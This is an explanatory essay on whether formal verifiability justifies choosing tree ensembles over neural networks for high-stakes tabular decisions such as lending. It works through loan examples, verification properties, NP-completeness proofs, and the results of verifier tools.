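# Whether verifiability justifies choosing tree ensembles over neural networks in high-stakes decisions

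## The argument for models that can be checked, and its terms

Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, which patient to see first and which benefit claims to investigate. These decisions are high-stakes because errors in them seriously harm people. The data is usually tabular, with one row per person and one column per feature, such as income or age. Organisations that learn a model from such a table mostly choose between tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, and neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of weighted sums. Since about 2018, some computer scientists have argued for trees on the ground that people can check them. But "check" can mean several things, and the argument supports different models depending on which meaning is used.

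### One application, scored three ways

*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) uses a toy example of a bank that knows each applicant's income in thousands of dollars, number of children and length of current contract. Its small decision tree has four leaves (end points). Applicants with a contract shorter than 10 get no loan if their income is below 30, and a high loan if it is 30 or more. Applicants with a contract of 10 or more get a medium loan if their income is below 50, and a high loan if it is 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 30, no children and a contract length of 9 therefore gets a high loan, and two comparisons are enough to see why.

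A gradient-boosted ensemble adds up many such trees. Training builds them one at a time, and each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. Here is an invented ensemble of three trees, for a lender that approves any applicant whose total is above zero:

| Tree | Rule | Value for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income of at least 30: +0.6; otherwise −0.9 | +0.6 |
| 2 | Contract of at least 10: +0.3; otherwise −0.4 | −0.4 |
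| 3 | At least one child and income below 50: −0.5; otherwise +0.1 | +0.1 |

The total is s = +0.3. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns it into a 57% predicted chance of repayment, and the lender approves. A random forest, the other main kind of ensemble, trains each tree on a random part of the data and averages the trees' outputs. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, write both kinds as f(x) = p(t₁(x) + … + t_B(x)), where B is the number of trees and p is a final step, such as dividing by B or converting the sum into a probability. After training, a proof about one kind works much like a proof about the other.

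A neural network starts from the same three numbers. Each unit in its first layer multiplies them by learned weights, adds the results and applies a simple function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. One unit might compute max(0, 0.05 × income − 0.4 × children + 0.1 × contract − 2), which comes to 0.4 for this applicant. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and the last layer produces a probability. The first layer combines income, children and contract, so no later number in the calculation depends on income alone.

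A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many tables. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) describes the most prominent one, TabPFN, which learned only from synthetic tables. To score the applicant, the model takes in the bank's past loans and their outcomes along with the applicant's row, and predicts without retraining. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares such models for lending.

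### Proving, reading and explaining

Suppose the bank wants to be sure that a longer contract never reduces the loan. It could test the tree on a sample of applicants and look for exceptions. Formal verification instead analyzes the model's structure to cover every possible applicant. According to *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), it either proves that the property always holds or produces a concrete counterexample. A program that does this is called a verifier.

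Sharma and Wehrheim show the procedure on their four-leaf tree. They wrote its rules as logical formulas for two applicants at once, then used Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, to search for a pair in which one applicant has the same income as the other and a contract at least as long, but gets a smaller loan. If no such pair had existed, the search would have proved that the tree never does this. Z3 found that an applicant with an income of 30 and a contract of 9 gets a high loan, while the same applicant with a contract of 10 gets a medium one. The five past loans in their example contain no such reversal, and the tree classifies all five correctly. Many readers would probably miss the fault, even though the tree takes only a minute to read.

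To read a model is to follow how it reaches its output, and a model is interpretable if it is small or structured enough for a person to read. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) compares models that predict household income from a US social survey. Its single decision tree can be described in four sentences, one for each leaf. Its boosted ensemble has 500 trees, each six questions deep with up to 2⁶ = 64 leaves, so describing it takes up to 32,000 sentences. The ensemble accounted for 55% of the variation in income among new respondents, and the single tree for 28%. However, a single four-leaf tree is a weak example of what interpretable models can do.

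A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the model has given its output. A lender might fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant, or report a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a thousand dollars less debt. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such an explanation cannot be entirely faithful, because if it matched the model everywhere, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation can also match most of a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin worked with, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model does not use race.

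*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) answers this objection by building a predictor from the explanations alone and measuring how much accuracy it loses against the original model. The loss was small on the datasets studied. The opaque model was also more accurate, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable model. This is a fair reply about averages, but a refused applicant still cannot tell from it whether the explanation of that particular refusal is faithful. The study also reports how easily the method can go wrong. The popular tool LIME stores its results under more than one key, and picking the obvious key reversed every local explanation. The researchers caught the error during development and wrote an automatic test for it.

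*Silas* (Bride, Hóu and colleagues, 2019), which describes a tree-learning tool of the same name, treats explainability and verifiability as separate requirements. The loan examples support this distinction. The four-leaf tree is readable but violates a property its owner would want, while a verifier may still be able to prove something about the 500-tree ensemble even though it is unreadable.

### Four properties on the loan example

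A property is a precise statement about a model's inputs and outputs. The four properties below recur throughout the research, and the three-tree ensemble is small enough to check each one by hand.

Local robustness concerns small changes to one applicant's data. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines a classifier f as locally robust around an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x. The lender's model is not locally robust around the example applicant, because with an income of 29.9, tree 1 contributes −0.9, the total falls to −1.2 and the lender refuses. For an applicant with an income of 35, an error of 2 in the income figure would not change the decision.

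A failure of this kind is not always a fault in the model. Any rule that approves some people and refuses others has a boundary with near-identical people on either side, so no such rule can be robust around everyone. Chandra and colleagues ran an existing verifier around 2,200 test points of a published tree ensemble and found 258 violations. In 35 of them, nearby training cases had different labels, so a jump was to be expected. In 137, the nearby cases all had the same label, and in the remaining 86 there were too few nearby cases to judge. They also point out that tree ensembles jump at their thresholds, while ordinary feed-forward networks have no such discontinuities. The structure of trees is therefore a disadvantage for robustness, even if it helps with proofs.

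Monotonicity means that raising a feature can move the result in only one direction. The model is monotone in feature i if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other features are equal. *Talking Trees* (2025) gives the standard credit example, that predicted risk of default should rise with the applicant's debt burden. In the three-tree ensemble, a higher income can move tree 1 from −0.9 to +0.6 and tree 3 from −0.5 to +0.1. It never lowers either tree's output and does not affect tree 2, so the sum cannot fall. This proves that the ensemble is monotone in income for every pair of applicants who differ only in income. Sharma and Wehrheim also define a strong version in which the other features may differ in any way. A lender would rarely want it for income, because it would forbid giving an applicant a smaller loan than someone with a slightly lower income and a far better credit history.

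In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) define a model as sensitive to a protected feature if two inputs exist that differ only in that feature and whose outputs differ by more than a chosen margin. If no such pair exists, the model is insensitive to the feature. A law might, for example, forbid the bank to count children. If the example applicant had one child, the total would become 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.3, a refusal, so the applicant with and without the child is a counterexample to insensitivity. The four-leaf tree has no rule about children, so reading it is enough to confirm that it is insensitive to them.

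Such a pair could be anywhere among all possible applicants, so the search is much wider than a check around one known person. The bank also learns little from a single pair about how many people the fault affects, so Naik and colleagues count the regions of inputs where such pairs occur. A clean result rules out only direct use of the protected column. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) extends its fairness question to pairs that differ in a proxy variable, a column that stands in for the protected one, but someone still has to name the proxy before a verifier can check for it.

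An output bound states that α ≤ f(x) ≤ β for every x. Adding the largest leaf of each tree gives 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0, and adding the smallest gives −1.8, so the predicted chance of repayment stays between 14% and 73% for every possible applicant. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call this property "plausibility of range". They previously called it "global safety", following other researchers, but dropped that name to avoid confusion with the engineering meaning of safety. How useful a bound is depends on α and β. A proof that a probability lies between 0 and 1 is a sanity check on the software and gives a lender no information about its decisions.

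The shortcut of adding up extreme leaves checks each leaf once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of leaves. It can overstate the range, because the extreme leaves of different trees may require incompatible applicants. Finding the exact range requires considering combinations of one leaf from each tree. Tree 3 has three leaves and the others have two each, which makes twelve combinations. Two are impossible because they require an income both below 30 and at least 50. The other ten each describe a box of applicants who all get the same score, and a verifier can check the boxes one by one. Trees look promising for proofs because the number of boxes is finite, however many applicants there might be. But that number can be enormous, with an upper limit of 2^(d·B) for B trees of depth d, or 2⁵⁰⁰ for 25 trees of depth 20.

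### Two arguments that favour different models

Most research on verifying learned models dealt with neural networks when Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suggested, in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications* (2018), that decision trees and random forests "may be more appropriate when verifiability is important". They were concerned with software whose defects can kill, such as collision avoidance in aircraft. Their argument is roughly that engineers can trace many safety requirements to patterns of inputs and outputs, and a proof that a model keeps to those patterns can support the case that the system is safe. Because trees' simple structure makes such proofs easier, the argument goes, engineers should choose them even though they can express less. In 2019 Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani extended the method to gradient boosting.

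They hedged this claim more than later uses of it might suggest. Both papers warn that large ensembles may be hard to verify because the number of combinations grows very quickly. They expected verification to scale better for trees than for networks, but noted that no established benchmark compared model types on both accuracy and verification. They also treated fairness towards individuals as a less critical use, where a probabilistic guarantee might be enough. Extending their argument from aircraft to loans is therefore a separate step. Bride and colleagues did something like this when they chose tree ensembles over neural networks, mainly because trees suit logical reasoning and partly because they predict well on tabular data. One of their motives was that some countries require lenders to give a reason for refusing a loan.

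Rudin's argument is about whether people can read a model and understand it. Rudin describes an interpretable model as usually having a form constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject, for example that risk rises with debt. Rudin denies that one definition can fit every field. For structured data, having few parts is often a good measure of interpretability, since people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or is secret because a company owns it.

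Several of Rudin's reasons concern how people use a score. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score in US courts, leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who cannot see how the score is calculated may not know to allow for that. The calculation uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is.

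These arguments do not support choosing an ensemble of 500 trees. Rudin groups boosted trees and random forests with deep neural networks as complex classifiers that simpler models can often match. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) describes simple models as small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, and calls the random forest a black box. Rudin also endorses a remark there by Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, that doctors cannot interpret "fifty trees hooked together". *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026), which cites Rudin, explains that with a boosted model of 200 trees of depth 4, a clinician who wants to know why it flagged a patient must piece together decision paths across many trees, where the same variable recurs at different thresholds.

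Rudin accepts some large models as interpretable. A lender could keep hundreds of refusal rules, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades", and show a refused client the one rule that applied. That rule justifies the refusal whatever else is in the file. A boosted ensemble usually offers nothing comparable, because every tree adds to every score. Rudin's definition also covers lightly constrained models, such as those whose output must increase with one variable. A 500-tree ensemble with that constraint would count as interpretable in this weak sense, but so would a neural network with the same constraint. Rudin even presents a neural network for images as interpretable, because it classifies a picture by comparing its parts with parts of known examples. Rudin distinguishes models that people can follow from models they cannot, and large tree ensembles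 mostly belong with large networks in the second group.

### The premises

Neither argument is therefore enough to justify choosing tree ensembles over neural networks in high-stakes decisions. The full case depends on five premises.

1. People can prove useful properties of trees. The trees have to be of the size that organisations deploy, and the properties have to be ones that matter to the people affected. In the worst case the task is hard: Devos and colleagues note that verification of tree ensembles is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

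2. People cannot prove the same properties of neural networks, or can do so only at much greater cost. If they can prove them about as cheaply, the first premise is no reason to prefer trees.

3. The loss of accuracy is small. A less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid, or misses more patients who are ill, and those errors are harms too. Rudin holds that on tabular data there is often no significant loss even with simple models. The opposition has become stronger since then, as tabular foundation models have, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks.

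4. Proof or readability improves decisions. Someone has to act on the counterexample or notice the bad rule, and the final decisions have to be better for it. Rudin's argument depends on this premise most heavily, because it asks a person to do the checking.

5. The law rewards proof or readability. If a regulator accepts a post-hoc explanation of any model, a lender gains little legally from a model that people can read or verify.

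## How hard it is in theory to prove something about trees and networks

The first two premises concern how much work it takes to prove a property of a tree ensemble, and whether the same proof takes more work for a neural network. Complexity theory describes how that work grows as models get larger. For a single tree, it grows slowly. Ensembles and networks are both hard to verify in the worst case, for much the same reason, so any theoretical advantage of ensembles has to come from finer differences.

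### A single tree

In a single tree, each leaf is a box of inputs that all get the same output, because every question on the way to the leaf limits one feature. In the bank's four-leaf tree, an applicant with an income of 35 and a contract of 6 falls into the box "contract below 10, income at least 30", where everyone gets a high loan.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses these boxes to calculate how large an error must be to change a result. For each leaf with a different result, the method calculates how far the applicant's figures would have to move to enter its box, counting only the feature that moves furthest. This measure, called the L∞ norm, lets every feature shift by up to the same amount. Here, the "no loan" leaf requires a fall in income of more than 5, and the "medium loan" leaf requires a contract longer by 4. The loan therefore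 stays the same as long as every figure is off by less than 4. The method finds this exact answer in one pass over the tree, and computing time grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

Properties that compare two applicants take slightly more work to check. To find out whether a tree is sensitive to the number of children, a program can go through every pair of leaves with different results and test whether two applicants who differ only in that feature could land in one leaf each. A tree with 64 leaves has at most 2,016 such pairs, which still takes very little computation.

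### Two trees, or two units

Proofs become difficult when a model adds outputs together. Suppose tree A gives +2 if income is below 30 and −1 otherwise, while tree B gives +2 if income is 40 or more and −1 otherwise. The highest leaf values of the two trees add up to 4, but no applicant can reach that total because no income is both below 30 and at least 40.

| Income | Tree A | Tree B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
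| Below 30 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 30 or more, but below 40 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 40 or more | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The true maximum is 1, so the total never exceeds 3, but the lender could not prove this with the quick bound of 4. Anything a bound of this kind proves is true, though it can fail to prove some true properties.

An exact answer requires working through the combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Two trees with two leaves each have only four combinations, while 500 trees with 8 leaves each have 8⁵⁰⁰, a number with 452 digits. Most of these combinations are impossible, but a program still has to rule them out.

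Neural networks have the same problem. Many use the function max(0, z), known as the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. An example is the small network relu(x) + relu(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1. Each term can reach 1, so adding their maxima gives an upper bound of 2. But the first term reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0. Neither unit ever receives a negative number, so the output is x + (1 − x), which is always 1. As with the trees, the loose bound comes from treating the parts as independent when they share an input.

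The exact method for networks also divides the problem into cases. Each ReLU either passes its number through or outputs zero. Once a program fixes which of the two each ReLU does, the network becomes a linear formula that standard methods can handle quickly. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note that n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases. The networks they studied, prototypes for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, have 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 10⁹⁰ cases.

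### Why nobody has a method that is always fast

The main theorems give strong reason to doubt that even a cleverer algorithm could avoid most of these cases for every model. Their proofs all translate a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a model. The puzzle has a set of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for every model would also give a fast method for 3-SAT and for thousands of other problems that no one has yet found a fast way to solve.

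In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) turn each clause into a small tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn. Only one path through the tree makes the clause false. If there are 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has the value −13, and every other leaf has the value +1. An input that makes all the clauses true gives a total of 13. If one or more clauses are false, the total is at most 12 − 13 = −1. Deciding whether this ensemble can output a positive number is therefore the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. The trees are only three tests deep, so the problem is hard even when the trees are small.

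This is already a question about an output bound, the simplest of the four properties in the loan example. It is also a special case of robustness, because when the error is large enough to cover every input, asking whether a nearby input can change the result is the same as asking whether any input can.

Katz and colleagues build the same puzzle out of ReLUs. If three inputs q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. That expression acts as a clause, and 1 − x acts as "not". The n clauses add up to n exactly when all of them are true. The network's inputs are real numbers, so the proof also needs a way to exclude values between 0 and 1. The one printed in the paper doesn't quite work because it also admits 0.5, but replacing it with x − relu(2x − 1), which is zero only at 0 and 1, fixes this. With that correction,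 the proof shows that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete.

Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, prove that even the narrower question of whether a model is sensitive to a single protected feature is NP-complete. They add one new variable to the puzzle and give it its own tree. When the variable is false, that tree outputs −1, and the other trees can never add enough to offset it. When it is true, the total can be positive if and only if the original puzzle has a solution, so flipping the variable can change the result only in that case. The new variable appears in just one tree, so the difficulty lies in working out what totals the other trees can produce together.

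Their proof needs trees of depth 3. Whether the problem is also hard at depth 2 is unknown, because the two-part version of the logic puzzle has a fast solution and so can't be used to prove hardness. Chandra and colleagues prove a similar result at depth 4 for what they call glitches, narrow ranges in which a steady rise in one feature makes the output jump one way and then back. A lender checking whether a model is sensitive to a protected column can avoid the search by deleting that column, which guarantees insensitivity to it in both networks and trees.

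NP-completeness also affects how easily people can check a verifier's result. If the verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by running the model on the inputs involved. When it reports instead that none exists, there is usually no way to confirm that as quickly, so a supervisor has to trust the verifier or check a proof that may be very long.

### Exact explanations cost as much as proofs

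The same theorems apply to explanations of individual decisions if those explanations have to be correct. An exact explanation can be a set of the applicant's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. In the three-tree ensemble from the loan example, the lender approves an applicant with an income of 30, no children and a contract of 9. The income and the absence of children are enough to guarantee approval, because the first and third trees contribute +0.6 and +0.1, and the second can subtract at most 0.4. Income alone is not enough, because an applicant with the same income but with a child and a short contract gets −0.3. Such a set is the closest thing a boosted ensemble has to the refusal rules that Rudin accepts as interpretable, though someone has to compute it for each applicant.

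Checking such an explanation is a verification task, because it means proving that no values of the remaining features would change the decision. For a single tree, a program can check the leaves that agree with the fixed features. For an ensemble, the task can be as hard as proving that the puzzle has no solution. With the clause trees of Kantchelian and colleagues, an input with a negative total is certain to keep its negative decision when no features are fixed exactly when no solution exists. The ReLU version of the puzzle leads to the same conclusion for networks.

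To find an explanation with no unnecessary features, a program can start with all the features and try dropping each in turn, putting it back only if the guarantee fails without it. With 20 features this takes 20 verification runs, and the result may not be the smallest possible set. The other common form of exact explanation is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Kantchelian and colleagues set out to solve this same problem, but they treat the person making the change as an attacker. Finding the least an applicant would have had to change is the same computational problem as finding the least a spammer must change to get past a filter.

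Methods such as LIME are fast partly because they give no such guarantee. Explaining a large tree ensemble exactly therefore doesn't necessarily take less computation than explaining a neural network exactly, although an ensemble of two or three trees remains manageable.

### Boxes that fit together

Chen and colleagues give a more precise account of when ensembles are hard to verify. They draw a graph with one point for each leaf of every tree and connect two leaves if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all connected to each other. According to Devos and colleagues, each clique with one leaf from every tree corresponds to one possible output of the ensemble. In the example of trees A and B, the graph has four points and three connections, one for each row of the table. The two +2 leaves are not connected.

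This works because if every pair of boxes in a collection overlaps, all the boxes share a point. That is not true of every shape. For example, any two sides of a triangle meet, but no point lies on all three. A program can therefore combine trees step by step. It lists the compatible pairs of leaves from the first two trees, replaces each pair with the box where they overlap, and compares those boxes with the leaves of the third tree. At each step it only has to compare the limits of boxes.

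It can also stop early. Suppose it merges A with B, and two other trees, C and D, but does not compare the two groups. Adding the two groups' maxima still gives a valid upper bound, and this bound is tighter than the sum of the four trees' best leaves because A and B now contribute 1 instead of 4. Stopping early makes the bound looser, but it is always valid, which suits a lender who needs only a sufficiently strong bound.

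For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues show that an exact check takes time proportional to the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. This time grows slowly enough to be manageable if either the number of trees or the number of features is small and fixed. For 500 trees of 8 leaves, the second quantity is 8,000ᵈ, which is 64 million for two features but about 10⁷⁸ for twenty. Credit data often has at least twenty columns, so the guarantee of a manageable running time covers few of the tables that lenders use.

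### What remains of the advantage

Verifying tree ensembles and verifying ReLU networks belong to the same worst-case complexity class, so theory does not support the claim that people can verify trees but not networks. Both models divide their inputs into finitely many pieces, but checking a piece is simpler for trees. A tree ensemble is constant on each piece, which is a box, so a program only has to compare one number with a limit. A ReLU network is linear on each piece, and the pieces can have slanted sides, so a program has to solve a small optimisation problem for each one.

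The number of pieces also grows differently in tree ensembles and networks. If an ensemble splits only on income and uses 20 thresholds, it divides the income line into at most 21 intervals, however the trees arrange those thresholds. A network can multiply its pieces from layer to layer. The function 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy produces two peaks, a third copy produces four, and ten copies, with 20 ReLUs in total, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 1,024 pieces. A trained network may never behave like this, but its structure allows it. Most tabular foundation models are transformers, which use exponential functions to weight each row, so no finite list of linear pieces describes them exactly.

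There are finitely many boxes, each with a constant output, so a program can in principle count them as well as search them. Naik and colleagues use this to count sensitive regions, and they found fewer in ensembles trained with regularisation, which discourages complicated models. But counting is usually harder than finding a single example. In the clause-tree construction, counting the boxes with a positive output means counting every solution to the puzzle. Naik and colleagues therefore compute an approximate count, with a stated margin of error and a stated chance of exceeding it.

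### Training ensembles that are easy to check

The most promising difference is that people who train trees can choose where the thresholds go. Trees A and B were difficult because both split on income, with thresholds 10 apart. If the bank only wants to know whether an error of up to 4 could change a decision, each applicant's possible incomes span only 8, so the error can affect at most one of the two trees. Adding the worst reachable leaf of each tree then gives the exact answer. With an error of up to 6, this sum can give the wrong answer. An applicant with an income of 35 could have a true income anywhere from 29 to 41, which makes each +2 leaf reachable, but no single income reaches both.

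*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) turns this observation into a condition on the whole model. An ensemble is "large-spread" for errors of up to k if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart. An error in one feature can then affect at most one tree, so a program can check the trees separately and combine the results. If each tree casts one vote, the program finds the smallest change that would flip each tree, sorts these changes by size, and checks whether the attacker's limit allows enough of the smallest ones to flip the majority. The running time is roughly proportional to the size of the ensemble, plus a little extra for sorting, and the method works for all the usual ways of measuring change.

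Boosted trees add scores instead of counting votes, which makes some cases harder. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that the check remains fast if every feature may shift by up to k independently, because the program can take the worst reachable leaf in each tree. If there is a limit on the total change across all features, the problem is NP-hard again, even for large-spread ensembles. The trees now differ in how much change it takes to flip them and in how far flipping them moves the score, so the attacker has to choose the best combination within the limit. In the proof, each tree tests one feature that no other tree uses, and flipping tree i takes a change of about sᵢ and adds sᵢ to the score. The attack succeeds only if some of these numbers add up exactly to a target, and deciding whether they do is another standard NP-complete problem.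 A method that fills in a table of possible limits still solves the problem quickly when the limit is a small whole number of steps.

The restriction reduces accuracy somewhat. The table shows results for the largest perturbation in the 2023 experiments, using ensembles of 101 trees, and the largest loss in the 2024 experiments on boosted trees.

| Dataset | Voting trees, ordinary | Voting trees, large-spread | Boosted trees, ordinary | Boosted trees, large-spread |
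|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images (two classes) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits (two classes) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malware detection | 0.98 | 0.88 | not tested | not tested |
| Web spam | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The loss was at most 0.03 in most of the 2023 comparisons, which also included smaller ensembles and smaller perturbations. Boosted trees lost nothing when each feature could shift independently. Calzavara and colleagues suggest this is because each new boosted tree compensates for the weaknesses of the earlier ones.

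These results may not carry over to lending. The datasets have between 254 and 784 features, which leaves plenty of room to keep different trees' thresholds apart. A loan table has far fewer columns, and some matter much more than others. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 200 and the bank wants to allow for errors of up to 2. Thresholds in different trees must then be more than 4 apart, so at most 50 trees can use income. In an ordinary ensemble of 500 trees, probably far more would. Calzavara and colleagues found that, even on their own datasets, any two trees from an ordinary random forest broke the condition, because the trees reused the same important features and thresholds.

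Some of the difficulty also moves from checking to training. Picking a large-spread group of a given size from an existing forest is NP-hard, so the 2023 method picks trees by a rule of thumb and pushes their thresholds apart. This is still a good tradeoff because the rule of thumb cannot lead to a false proof. If it does badly, the result is a less accurate model or a failed training run, and both are visible before anyone uses the model.

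The guarantee covers only local robustness around a known applicant. It does not help a lender prove that a protected feature never matters for anyone, because the proof by Ahmad and colleagues works even when that feature occurs in a single tree. Researchers have also designed restricted types of network that are easier to verify. According to Calzavara and colleagues, those gains have been shown in experiments, whereas the large-spread condition comes with a proof that checking stays fast. They leave open whether a similar approach could work for deep networks.

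### Whether the worst case matters

These theorems all rely on models built to encode logic puzzles, which are not what lenders deploy as credit models. NP-completeness does not show how often training produces an ensemble that is hard to check, as the researchers who proved the theorems acknowledge. Kantchelian and colleagues add that ensembles from common training methods may be "practically easy to evade", and Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs in a network. Chandra and colleagues solved most of their cases for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half, although the problem is NP-complete.

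The reply is sound, but it helps networks as much as trees, and it does not mean that trained ensembles are always easy to verify. When Calzavara and colleagues ran a general-purpose verifier on an ordinary forest of 101 trees for recognising digits, it settled most test images within a second but had not settled about 4% after ten minutes each. On boosted trees for the same digits, a general-purpose verifier was about as fast as their specialised one, and they had no clear explanation for this. Difficulty can vary a lot between similar-looking models and between inputs to the same model.

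Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) provide more direct evidence about tabular data in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. They varied the size of random forests on datasets that included German credit records and card fraud, and measured how long an exact solver took to check them. The time grew exponentially, or at least as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made checking between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. So the steep growth that the theorems allow does occur in forests trained on financial data. Training methods that gave good accuracy for little training time typically produced models that took a long time to verify.

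## What verifiers have proved about trained models

Steep growth in checking time matters to a lender only if its model is too large for the verifier. A run can end in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. Researchers usually count both proofs and counterexamples as settled cases because both answer the question, but only a proof assures the lender that the property holds. By 2026, tools could settle most yes-or-no questions about ensembles of several hundred trees on tabular data, though the property often failed. Other tools had proved more than a thousand properties of neural networks.

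### From 25 trees to 800

In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built VoTE, a tool that works through the compatible combinations of leaves one tree at a time. If two boxes do not overlap, it drops that combination and every combination that extends it. At each split it explores the smaller part first, because small parts run into contradictions sooner. A separate component checks each remaining box's output against the property and stops at the first failure.

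This was practical for up to 25 trees, with depths of up to 20, on data with few features. Veritas (Devos et al., 2021) also searches for compatible leaves, but it can stop early and still give valid upper and lower bounds. It became a standard tool for checking local robustness. Checking sensitivity requires a wider search, because both applicants in the pair are unknown.

*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest results on sensitivity. Its tool, SViM, searches for two applicants who match on every feature except the protected one but whose scores fall on opposite sides of the decision cutoff by a chosen margin. SViM expresses this search as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each applicant, yes-or-no variables record which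 side of each threshold in the trees the applicant falls on, and further variables select one leaf per tree. If a solver shows that no values meet all the conditions, the ensemble is insensitive to the protected feature at that margin.

Much of the speed comes from recognizing that changing one feature affects only the trees that use it. Suppose the lender asks whether the number of children can ever move an applicant's predicted chance of repayment from above 58% to below 42%. In the three-tree ensemble, only tree 3 uses the number of children, so the other two trees give both applicants the same values. Tree 3 can change the total by at most 0.6, but moving from 58% to 42% requires a change of about 0.65. The number of children therefore can't cause such a move, and the solver doesn't need to search the other trees. Varshney and colleagues add this reasoning to the program as an extra condition.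 Together with a related condition, it made the solver up to ten times faster.

In tests, SViM settled all 1,290 cases with two possible decisions within its limit of an hour on one processor core. Each case combined an ensemble, a feature and a margin, and the ensembles had 4 to 800 trees and 8 to 22 features. The earlier tool by Ahmad and colleagues timed out on 205 cases, and a version of Kantchelian and colleagues' method timed out on 153. SViM also settled all 538 cases with more than two possible decisions, while Veritas, which the researchers adapted for these cases, settled only two.

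The largest ensembles, with 500 and 800 trees, predict credit risk from the 20 columns of a German dataset, so the results are fairly direct evidence about lending. Varshney and colleagues summarise the range as up to 800 trees of depth 8, but no single model had both. The 800-tree models had an average depth of 4 or 5, and the models of depth 8 had 60 trees. The problem is still hard in general. The same researchers prove that it is NP-hard even when each tree has only one split, which settles the cases that Ahmad and colleagues had left open.

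SViM ran faster when several features could change at once, because fewer features had to match between the two applicants. A lender could therefore test a protected feature together with its suspected proxies.

A counterexample can be correct without describing a possible applicant. In Varshney and colleagues' test of an ensemble that reads handwritten digits, one counterexample pair consists of two meaningless blobs, which the model classifies as a 3 and an 8. To get more realistic pairs, they steered the search towards common feature values and excluded regions that contain no data. The average distance between a counterexample and the nearest data fell from 0.57 to 0.17. However, if the search skips a region, finding no counterexample does not prove that the property holds there, and a future applicant could fall into that region.

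### How often the property holds

Chandra and colleagues count proofs and counterexamples separately for glitches, as when a model rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. Their tool, Vikriti, searched 15 ensembles one feature at a time. Across 1,061 searches, it found a glitch in 771, proved that no glitch of the chosen size existed in 266, and ran out of time in 24. It settled 98% of the searches, but only a quarter ended in a proof. Two models with hundreds of features account for more than two-thirds of the searches, and without them the share of proofs falls to 18%.

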